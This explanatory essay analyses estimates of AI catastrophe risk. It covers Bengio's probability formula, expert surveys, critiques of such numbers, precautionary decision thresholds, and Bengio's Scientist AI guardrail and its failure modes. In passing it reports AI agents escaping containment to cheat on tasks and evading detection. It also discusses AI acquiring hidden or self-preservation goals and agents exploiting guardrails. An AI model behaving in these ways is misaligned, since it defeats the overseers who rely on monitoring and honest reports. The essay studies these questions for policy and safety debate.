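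This last claim holds only under some conditions. If 10,000 groups have access to a dangerous system and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. With only 10 groups it is 0.1 per cent, so cutting the number of groups a thousandfold cuts the risk more than 600-fold. If each group's chance of misuse is instead 1 in 100, misuse is practically certain with 10,000 groups, and the chance is still nearly 10 per cent with 10, so the same restriction cuts the risk only about tenfold. Limiting access works best when almost everyone can be trusted, and much less well if the systems are so hard to control that even careful owners often fail.

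Besides extinction, Bengio also counted as catastrophes the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe harm to human rights and democracy. The ten-year limit applies only to A, so the catastrophe could come later. For both reasons, a result from this poll isn't directly comparable to an estimate of extinction within ten years.

### Averaging the answers

Few people can honestly say that PB is 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.5. Bengio advised calculating the risk for each plausible set of answers, such as those from a poll of experts, and then averaging the results. Averaging the answers first and putting those averages into the formula can produce a very different number.

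Suppose the low and high cases in the table are equally likely to be right. The average of the two risks is

(1.1% + 77.8%) ÷ 2 ≈ 39%.

If we average the inputs first, they become 0.55, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.375, and the formula gives

0.55 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) × 0.625 = 22%.

The gap appears because the worrying answers occur together. In the high case, superhuman AI arrives soon, people misuse it and the defences fail. Averaging the inputs ignores this connection. It would give the right result if the four answers varied independently, so that knowing a person's view on A didn't help predict their view on D. That seems unlikely, since someone who expects AI to become very capable very soon will usually also doubt that today's defences can stop it.

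The 39 per cent is the right number for an expected-value calculation, like the average for the advisers who were undecided between 1 and 30 per cent. But a government that used it to plan would be preparing for a future nobody had predicted, because it doesn't describe either of the two cases.

### Bengio's own numbers

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he saw about a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The middle case above gives the same figure, but so do answers of 0.9, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With those answers, superhuman AI is very likely to arrive and the defences have an even chance of working, so improving the defences would be a more promising use of money. Two people who both put the risk at 20 per cent may therefore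 favour quite different measures.

In the June 2023 post, Bengio estimated with 95 per cent confidence that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2028 and 2043. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. He evidently didn't intend the newer range to be very precise, since in August he used it for human-level AI, with slightly less confidence.

If Bengio thought in proportions, with half the expected time as likely as double, the midpoint of the range is √(5 × 20) = 10 years, which fits an answer to A of roughly one half. If he instead spread the probability evenly over the years, only about a third of it would fall in the first ten. Statement A also requires the system to be affordable for a midsize company, which would lower the answer further.

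Bengio has since relied less on an estimate of his own. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published about a year after the poll, he gave no personal estimate and cited the 5 per cent median from a survey of AI researchers. In October 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could pose a danger within 10 years. Three months later he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". That remark can't be used to update his 20 per cent estimate, because a big margin below 20 could be 10 or 2, and he may no longer have been starting from 20.

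### Surveys of experts

Bengio cited the AI Impacts survey already mentioned in connection with Hinton's range. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts, 18,459 of the addresses worked, and the response rate was 15 per cent. With a rate that low, the results could be skewed if people who were already anxious about AI were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show how worried the other 85 per cent were.

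They gave random subsets of people different versions of a question to see how much the wording mattered, and it mattered a lot. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the version where 51 per cent did so, the median must be at least 10 per cent. The famous 5 per cent median comes from another version with no deadline, which 1,321 people answered, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

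The researchers' forecasts of AI progress varied even more with the wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap of nearly 70 years. People who had thought this through probably wouldn't have answered that way, and there is no reason to think they had thought harder about extinction.

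Still, the survey shows that concern extends beyond a fringe. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely bad.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 it promised in the *FAQ* on its methods that the results would come soon. Other groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute, have since published newer figures. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in areas such as geopolitics. Between May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put this at 2 per cent by 2100 if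 AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about Bengio's statement A.

The institute had also held a tournament in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows the tournament's results beside the later ones.

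| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | By | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, late 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | extinction or similar loss of power | no date | 5% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | about 3% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, slow progress | over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
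| AI experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

The Metaculus figure, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is based on a mean and the rest are medians. Most of these answers are well below Bengio's 20 per cent, but he was estimating a broader set of catastrophes.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the talks was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the AI researchers' answers to who chose to attend. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Perhaps their estimates are low because they haven't looked into the problem. But people who are already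 frightened are more likely to take up AI safety, so the estimates of those who have looked into it may be too high.

### Are such probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail in this case.

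One way is to count past cases. An insurer knows how often similar drivers have crashed, but no species has yet built a superintelligence, and we can't infer whether humans would lose control of one from the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The last is to trust the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the risk at 12 per cent, over a hundred times the estimate of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds after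 months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Bengio's formula doesn't escape this criticism. It looks like a calculation from theory, but a product of four guesses is a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not make up for the lack of a method. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. On a set of events with widely varying probabilities, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

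Their conclusion that nobody can detect systematic exaggeration of rare risks goes too far, because one could check a forecaster's record on rare events alone. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance each and none of them happens, there is reason to suspect exaggeration, since correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5 per cent of the time. This check can't settle whether someone who is good at predicting floods and bank failures is also good at predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence.

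*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters predict AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecasting", is taking part. So far the forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. People can check the forecasts of small disasters, and the results might help them judge the forecasts of large ones, but it is unclear whether small accidents and a takeover have enough in common for this to work.

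Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance can never recover if it happens. They admit that there may also be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk, but leave those out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. That is a defensible principle about government, but it doesn't help anyone work out how large the risk is.

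They also don't keep to their own scepticism throughout. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. One reader asked in a comment how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. Another reader pointed out that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning for asteroids but is hard to define for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, to satisfy customers who want products that do as they're told. This problem directly affects Bengio's poll. His condition of no new regulation is clearer than "doing nothing", but respondents still have to guess how much the companies would do voluntarily.

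Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which are settled within a few years and so give forecasters a track record. They warn that the milestones need careful definitions. Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but defined parity by performance in graduate exams. With a stricter definition, Bengio's statement A could become a forecast of the kind they accept, and evidence could accumulate on how well people predict it. The main difficulty is with B, C and D, which concern how people and machines would behave in conditions nobody has observed.

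Bengio took up the same objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, though not in reply to them. He conceded that no one has quantitative models of future AI and its politics like those climate scientists use, so subjective probabilities are the only numbers available. He would trust the survey's 5 per cent "to some extent", much as one trusts economists' long-term predictions. Asked whether such figures are enough to drive policy, he answered, "No, not alone". He still thought them an important signal, because experts have absorbed a lot of knowledge that they can use but can't spell out.

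The comparison with economists is generous, since they can check their predictions and learn from their mistakes. Intuition without such feedback is less trustworthy, and Bengio's own intuition about timing had been wrong by decades. But he doesn't need the 5 per cent to be accurate. He places more weight on arguments without numbers, such as the argument that an AI could acquire a dangerous goal in many plausible ways, the simplest being that a person gives it one.

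Bengio and his critics agree that a survey median shouldn't decide policy by itself, but they disagree about what a government should assume when it has no better estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want to restrict AI must first justify their estimates, while Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

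## Bengio's argument that uncertainty calls for precaution

Bengio's demand for very strong evidence comes from his July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Most of the essay is a series of replies to about a dozen reasons people had given him for not worrying. The replies share one argument, which Bengio never numbered but which runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI that equals or exceeds human abilities behave as its developers intend.
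2. Nobody knows when such an AI will arrive. It could take decades or only a few years.
3. If people lost control of it, the harm could be irreversible, up to human extinction.
4. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, and possibly decades.
5. So a society that waits for proof of the danger may act too late.
6. Anyone who says there is nothing to worry about therefore needs very strong evidence. Until someone supplies it, governments should take precautions.

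In support of step 1, Bengio wrote that the people telling him not to worry couldn't describe a satisfactory method for controlling even the AI systems of 2024. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. He doesn't think control is impossible, and in the 2024 essay he called for a massive effort to find a method.

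For step 2 he pointed out that most AI researchers, like him, had failed to foresee ChatGPT. He also thought that once an AI matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and superintelligence might follow within months. In July 2026 he told UN News (2026) that AI was "approaching or surpassing human capabilities in many domains" and outpacing governments' ability to adapt. That strengthens the case for hurrying, but also makes it depend less on ignorance about timing than it did in 2024.

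Steps 2 and 4 matter most together. Suppose a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, and superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now, the range Bengio gave in 2023. If governments start today, the chance that AI arrives before the treaty is 3 ÷ 15, or 20 per cent. If they first spend four years gathering evidence, the chance rises to 7 ÷ 15, or about 47 per cent.

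Step 6 is harder to defend. It works against LeCun, who says he has no worries at all, but not against a critic who grants a small risk and objects to a particular law. Bengio also didn't specify how strong the evidence would have to be. If nobody could ever produce enough, the precautions would become permanent.

### What scientists may claim and how governments should act

Bengio explained in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, why he saw no contradiction between admitting ignorance and asking for drastic action. He took the point from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, that caution means different things in science and in decision-making.

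Bengio's example was a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and "take all the necessary precautions". Bengio thinks AI researchers should share Fermi's caution about making claims they can't support and Szilard's caution about what might happen if they are wrong, which means acting even when they are uncertain.

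The example is persuasive partly because we know that the chain reaction worked. It also shows that assuming the worst doesn't settle which action is cautious. One of Szilard's precautions was to help write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb, and that letter helped start the American bomb programme. AI companies reason in a similar way when they say they must stay at the frontier to make AI safe.

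In the same post, Bengio criticised people who say they are certain of doom. He favours a Bayesian approach, which means keeping every view that fits the facts and weighting each by how well it fits. Someone certain of catastrophe gives every other view a weight of zero.

Bengio has used the uncertainty to support both mild and strong measures. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he wrote that disagreement among experts signalled "great uncertainty" and that, with such high stakes, this was reason enough for more research. But he had already signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause, and in the 2024 essay he suggested that slowing down might be worthwhile. In October 2026 he put it more firmly: "We need to slow down." Uncertainty alone easily justifies more research, which reduces uncertainty and costs little, but slowing a whole industry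 needs a further argument about what would be lost through the delay and how much risk it would remove.

### The 1 per cent remark

Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody should accept the risk of an event as terrible as extinction or the destruction of democracies, "even if there was only a 1% chance" of it, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in October 2025. A year later, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he went further: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

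Bengio probably doesn't mean the later remark literally. In the 2024 essay he wanted people to make sure that the probability of extinction was "infinitesimal", which implies that he would accept a small enough risk. Taken literally, the remark is the worst-case rule, since the probability no longer matters. It would then rule out every option a government has, because all of them, including a ban on AI, carry some chance of catastrophe.

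The essay itself fits an expected-value reading better. Bengio wrote that rational decision-making means following "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle", and asked readers to add up the risks and benefits of each choice. On this reading, a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable because 1 per cent of an enormous loss is still a greater loss than prevention would cause.

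Calculating expected value requires a probability, though, and Bengio says nobody has a reliable one. The burden of proof determines what a government should assume in the meantime. If the optimists must supply the evidence and haven't, the government can't treat the risk as zero. This weak form of precaution is enough to support the essay's conclusion that governments should take the danger seriously and pay for research and safeguards.

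Bengio wrote that if the world could coordinate perfectly, people could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. This is the strong form of precaution, in which nobody may build until the risk is known to be trivial. He uses the weak form for the world as it is, and would use the strong form only if the world could enforce it.

He has also used the 1 per cent figure to argue for funding safety research that might fail. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't just sit and watch if there was even a 1 per cent chance that everyone would die. Funding such research is much easier to accept than banning everything that carries a 1 per cent risk.

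### When precaution pays

On expected value, a precaution is worth taking if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution.

Dividing both sides by the share and the loss gives a threshold. The government should act if

probability > cost ÷ (share × loss).

If a measure removes a fifth of the risk of catastrophe and the loss would be 1,000 times the measure's cost, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.5 per cent. If the loss would be only 20 times the cost, that threshold rises to 1 ÷ (0.2 × 20) = 25 per cent.

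| Loss compared with cost | Threshold | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.5% | act | act | act |
| 100 times | 5% | don't act | act | act |
| 20 times | 25% | don't act | don't act | act |

People who disagree about the risk should therefore agree on measures that impose little burden. Bengio's essay contains several candidates, such as having non-profit organisations compete to design better tests of AI systems, and giving civil society and independent scientists seats on AI companies' boards. People can adopt these without settling whether the risk is 1 or 95 per cent, provided the measures work and extinction would be at least 1,000 times worse than the burden they impose.

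A long halt to AI development, which MIRI wants, would cost far more than a modest rule but might also remove more of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A modest rule costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, while a worldwide halt costs 50 units and removes nine tenths. Compared with doing nothing, the halt is worthwhile if the risk is above 50 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000), or about 5.6 per cent.

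However, the halt should be compared with the modest rule rather than with doing nothing, because the government could adopt the rule instead. The halt removes an extra 70 per cent of the risk for an extra 49 units, so it is the better choice only if the risk is above 49 ÷ (0.7 × 1,000) = 7 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should prefer the rule, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should prefer the halt.

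If secret projects weaken the halt so that it removes only half the risk, its advantage over the modest rule falls to 30 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 49 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000), or about 16 per cent. The person at 10 per cent should switch back to the modest rule, while the person at 95 per cent should still want the halt. Hedgers and near-certain pessimists can therefore disagree about a halt even if they agree about how bad extinction would be, and the hedgers' answer depends heavily on whether anyone could enforce the halt.

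All these calculations use a single probability. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, compare rules for people who don't have one. In one of their examples, a doctor must either treat a patient aggressively or wait and watch, and knows only a range for the probability of illness. The treatment always works but has side effects. Under the worst-case rule, the doctor treats if the top of the range is above the threshold. Under a less extreme rule, minimax regret, the doctor works out how much worse, at most, each option could turn out than the other, and picks the option for which that difference is smaller. Here that means treating if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

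Hinton said experts could agree only that the risk was very likely between 1 and 99 per cent. The midpoint is 50 per cent, so a government using minimax regret would adopt even the measure with the 25 per cent threshold. If evidence ruled out everything above 40 per cent, the midpoint would drop to 20.5 per cent and the government would reject the same measure. Minimax regret comes closest to Hinton's and Bengio's claim that ignorance is a reason for caution, but it supports them only because the top of the range is so high.

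Dominitz and Manski also discuss dangers that nobody has thought of. They cite an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. This could be a good reason to be wary of building something cleverer than ourselves, but only if the surprises from building would be worse than those from waiting. AI might bring unexpected cures, and a long halt could go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen.

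### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely it is that God exists. Some critics think warnings about AI have the same fault. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify any sacrifice, and so would any other far-fetched story about the end of the world.

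Bengio replied that the probabilities involved are not tiny. He cited the 5 per cent median from the survey of AI researchers and wrote that such figures "are not Pascal's wager territory". He added that his argument doesn't depend on infinite losses, because AI could do unacceptable but finite harm well before extinction.

The reply succeeds if the probability is a few per cent, though Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no survey can establish this. Bengio's point about finite losses is more useful. With a loss of 1,000 times the cost, the threshold for our modest rule was 0.5 per cent, and a far-fetched story wouldn't meet it. If the loss is a trillion times the cost, the threshold drops to 1 in 200 billion, and almost any story would meet it. Anyone who wants to avoid Pascal's conclusion has to limit how large the loss can be, even when it is the loss of humanity.

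### Delay also costs lives

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Both acting and not acting carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. A government that delays AI because it might kill people may also delay medicines that would have saved lives.

Bengio accepts that AI's benefits count as well as its risks. In the 2024 essay he wrote that doubling life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that it might be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". He also wrote that many people who want to accelerate AI development have a financial interest in doing so, which may be true but doesn't change how many people would die because of a delay.

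One can roughly calculate how much a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction to save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year, and some 8 billion are alive. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation, so the delay would have to lower it by more than that. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent would then need the delay to remove 7.5 per cent of that risk, which seems possible. At 1 per cent, the delay would need to remove three quarters of the risk, which is a lot to expect from one year.

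This counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a late cure would not.

Sunstein's objection therefore refutes the slogan that no risk is acceptable, but not the expected-value argument. Sunstein has defended a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes. His objection also shows that any benefits of AI lost to a precaution should be counted against it. People who want to slow AI often leave these benefits out.

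### Fear and authoritarian control

Another worry is that frightened people will accept too much control. A government that can inspect every data centre and decide who may train a powerful model could use the same powers against its opponents. A world body strong enough to stop every dangerous project would be even harder to resist if the wrong people ran it.

Bengio shares this fear. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) named concentration of power, destructive acts by weak groups and loss of control to AI as three kinds of catastrophic risk. He told Wiblin in their interview that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. Such a regime might be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century, because AI could help it watch everyone, shape public opinion and find its enemies.

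Bengio proposes sharing control of advanced AI, starting with a group of countries that promise to develop it safely, never use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He thinks such a coalition would be less vulnerable to one bad member than a single company or government would be. In September 2026 he told AFP that AI needs "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", as The Korea Times reported, and compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons.

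This is a reasonable aim, but parts of his programme would still create powerful tools. In the 2024 essay he discussed advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority the parties had jointly chosen. The scheme would be only as safe as that authority, and a coalition of democracies can change when its members elect different governments.

The danger that a precaution will itself cause harm also affects how high the risk from AI must be to justify it. Suppose a measure removes a fifth of the extinction risk but raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship by 1 percentage point, and that the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the measure removes 2 points of it and adds the equivalent of 0.5, so it does more good than harm. If the risk is 1 per cent, the measure removes only 0.2 points and does more harm than good. The lower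 someone's estimate of the risk from AI, the more they should worry about the side effects of precautions, so a person who finds even a 1 per cent risk unacceptable has to examine them especially carefully.

### A guardrail that blocks risky actions

Bengio has also tried to build this kind of caution into an AI system. Since 2023 he has been working on "Scientist AI", which would estimate what is true without having goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that can veto another AI's actions.

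In his 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued that because the same data can fit many theories, an AI that settles on one may be confidently wrong. A safer system would keep track of all the plausible theories and refuse an action if any of them predicted major harm. If the true theory is among them, an action that passes this check is safe.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explained the idea by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could go wrong because the member with the true theory may be outvoted. Listening to the most worried member is safer, although less plausible theories should carry less weight.

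Their rule first multiplies each theory's probability, given the data, by the probability of harm if the theory is true. It then selects the theory with the highest product and blocks the action if the probability of harm under that theory exceeds a fixed limit.

Say an AI agent running a power grid wants to switch off a line for repairs, and the limit is 10 per cent.

| Theory | Probability of theory | Chance of blackout if true | Product |
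|---|---|---|---|
| The other lines are sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| One of them is faulty | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

The average chance of a blackout is 0.0009 + 0.05, or about 5 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious rule picks the faulty-line theory, which puts the chance at 50 per cent, so it blocks the action.

Now engineers inspect the lines, and the probability of a fault drops to 0.1 per cent. The product for that theory becomes 0.0005, while the product for the reassuring theory is about 0.001. The guardrail therefore uses the reassuring theory and lets the agent go ahead. In this example, the guardrail switches theories once the probability of a fault falls below about 0.2 per cent.

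This is a small-scale version of Bengio's 2024 argument. A plausible theory of disaster is enough to block the action, even if the theory is probably false, and strong evidence is needed to allow it. Unlike under the worst-case rule, a frightening theory with little support eventually stops counting under the guardrail. The guardrail also specifies exactly how strong the evidence must be, which the essay did not.

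### What the guardrail can miss

Bengio and Cohen's group proved that, with enough data, the theory chosen by this rule will predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start and that the observations are independent of one another. The second assumption fails for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, so they also analysed a version that keeps a set of the more probable theories and uses the one that predicts the most harm.

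They tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown payoffs for up to 25 rounds, and a payoff above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The game imitates situations in which pursuing profit conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, the most cautious guardrails prevented most explosions, but they rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. Less cautious settings did about as well as averaging over the theories.

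Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent chance of harm per action. If each of 25 independent actions carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one harm is about 93 per cent (1 − 0.9^25). A limit that sounds strict for one decision can therefore be far too loose for a system that makes thousands. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 independent actions, the limit would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per action.

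A more serious problem is that the system may lack a true theory altogether. In the 2024 post, Bengio explained that a false theory of disaster only makes the guardrail too cautious, while a missing true theory can make it confidently wrong. The system can't find the missing theory by searching the ones it already has, since it gives the missing one almost no probability. Bengio proposed giving it all the theories people have written down, so that it would miss only those that humans had missed too. This may not be enough to protect against a danger from machines cleverer than any human.

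The 2024 paper listed other unsolved problems, including how to define harm in ordinary language, how to calculate these probabilities fast enough, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

### Why Bengio became more optimistic

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to turn this research into a working system. Seven months later, he told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" three years before, when he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He told Wiblin in April that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematics, not a single breakthrough. During those months he had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which a system would be safe.

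Bengio thinks today's AI systems pick up unwanted goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI would avoid both. Its training data would distinguish established facts, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, from claims. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, it should learn that they hold a false belief. Developers would also never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so, like a weather model, it would predict events without having a reason to influence them.

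The mathematics appeared in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

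They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If it had to get 30 unrelated questions wrong in the harmful direction, with an even chance on each, only about one predictor in a billion would do so. But the errors might be related, since one hidden goal could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that training gives such goals no direct reward, which should keep C small. These arguments are about how training should behave, and nobody can yet measure C and R in a full-scale version, because the paper sets out requirements for part of the system without a finished method for meeting them.

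The newer guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if answering would raise that probability too much. This partly meets Sunstein's objection, because the calculation now includes the risk of doing nothing.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover people who misuse an honest system, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They also acknowledge that it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger, which is the missing-theory problem again. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent checks before an agent takes a consequential action such as installing a software patch.

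Bengio admitted to Goldman that many people who worry about AI catastrophe don't share his optimism. One reader of the Wiblin interview doubted that a system which only answers questions could compete with one that acts, comparing an army whose machine advises on where to aim with one whose machine shoots. Bengio answers that developers could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal safely. Another reader thought most people would ignore an honest AI's warnings, or build superintelligence anyway for fear that somebody more reckless would do it first. Bengio largely agrees with this second objection, so he wants treaties as well as better technology.

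Money and time are also short. When Bengio spoke to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system to rival the leading companies' models would cost billions. The Canadian and German grant covers only part of the difference.

In October 2026 Bengio asked companies to slow down, and wrote in the same article that he had "never been more confident" that AI could remain under human control. These statements are consistent, because a delay of a few years could remove much of the risk if a solution is a few years away, whereas it might only postpone the catastrophe if nobody had any idea how to make AI safe. In the earlier example, a measure costing 50 units that removed a fifth of the risk was worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe was above 25 per cent. If the measure gave researchers time to finish a safe design, and so removed three fifths of the risk, that threshold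 would fall to about 8 per cent. Bengio therefore has a better reason to ask for a delay now than he had when he despaired, as long as Scientist AI works and companies use it.

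## MIRI's near-certain case: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer delay than Bengio does, and uncertainty isn't their reason for it. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, literally everyone on Earth will die.

*The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), a defence of the book on the forum LessWrong, points out that the book's claim is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares make no confident prediction about when superintelligence will arrive, and they have some hope for narrow AI systems that work on medical problems. "It" means an AI that is clever enough to defeat humanity and is built before people understand such systems far better. A chatbot that puts people out of work doesn't count.

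### Systems that nobody designed

The argument starts with how engineers train a language model to predict the next word of a text. For each of the model's hundreds of billions of weights, or connection strengths, a program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given the right word a better chance. If the model gave the right word a probability of 30 per cent, and a slightly higher value for one weight would have made it 30.01, the program raises that weight slightly. It adjusts all the others up or down by the same test, and repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers call the procedure gradient descent.

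Nobody ever needs to know what a particular weight is for, so the system is grown and not crafted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its future behaviour from its DNA. In a mixed review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk thought their account of training was the best explanation of AI for non-technical readers he had seen, and few critics dispute this part of the case.

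### Goals that nobody chose

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a liking for sex and rich food rather than a wish to spread their genes. The effect was the same at the time. When people became clever enough to make contraceptives and ice cream, they could satisfy those likings without having more children.

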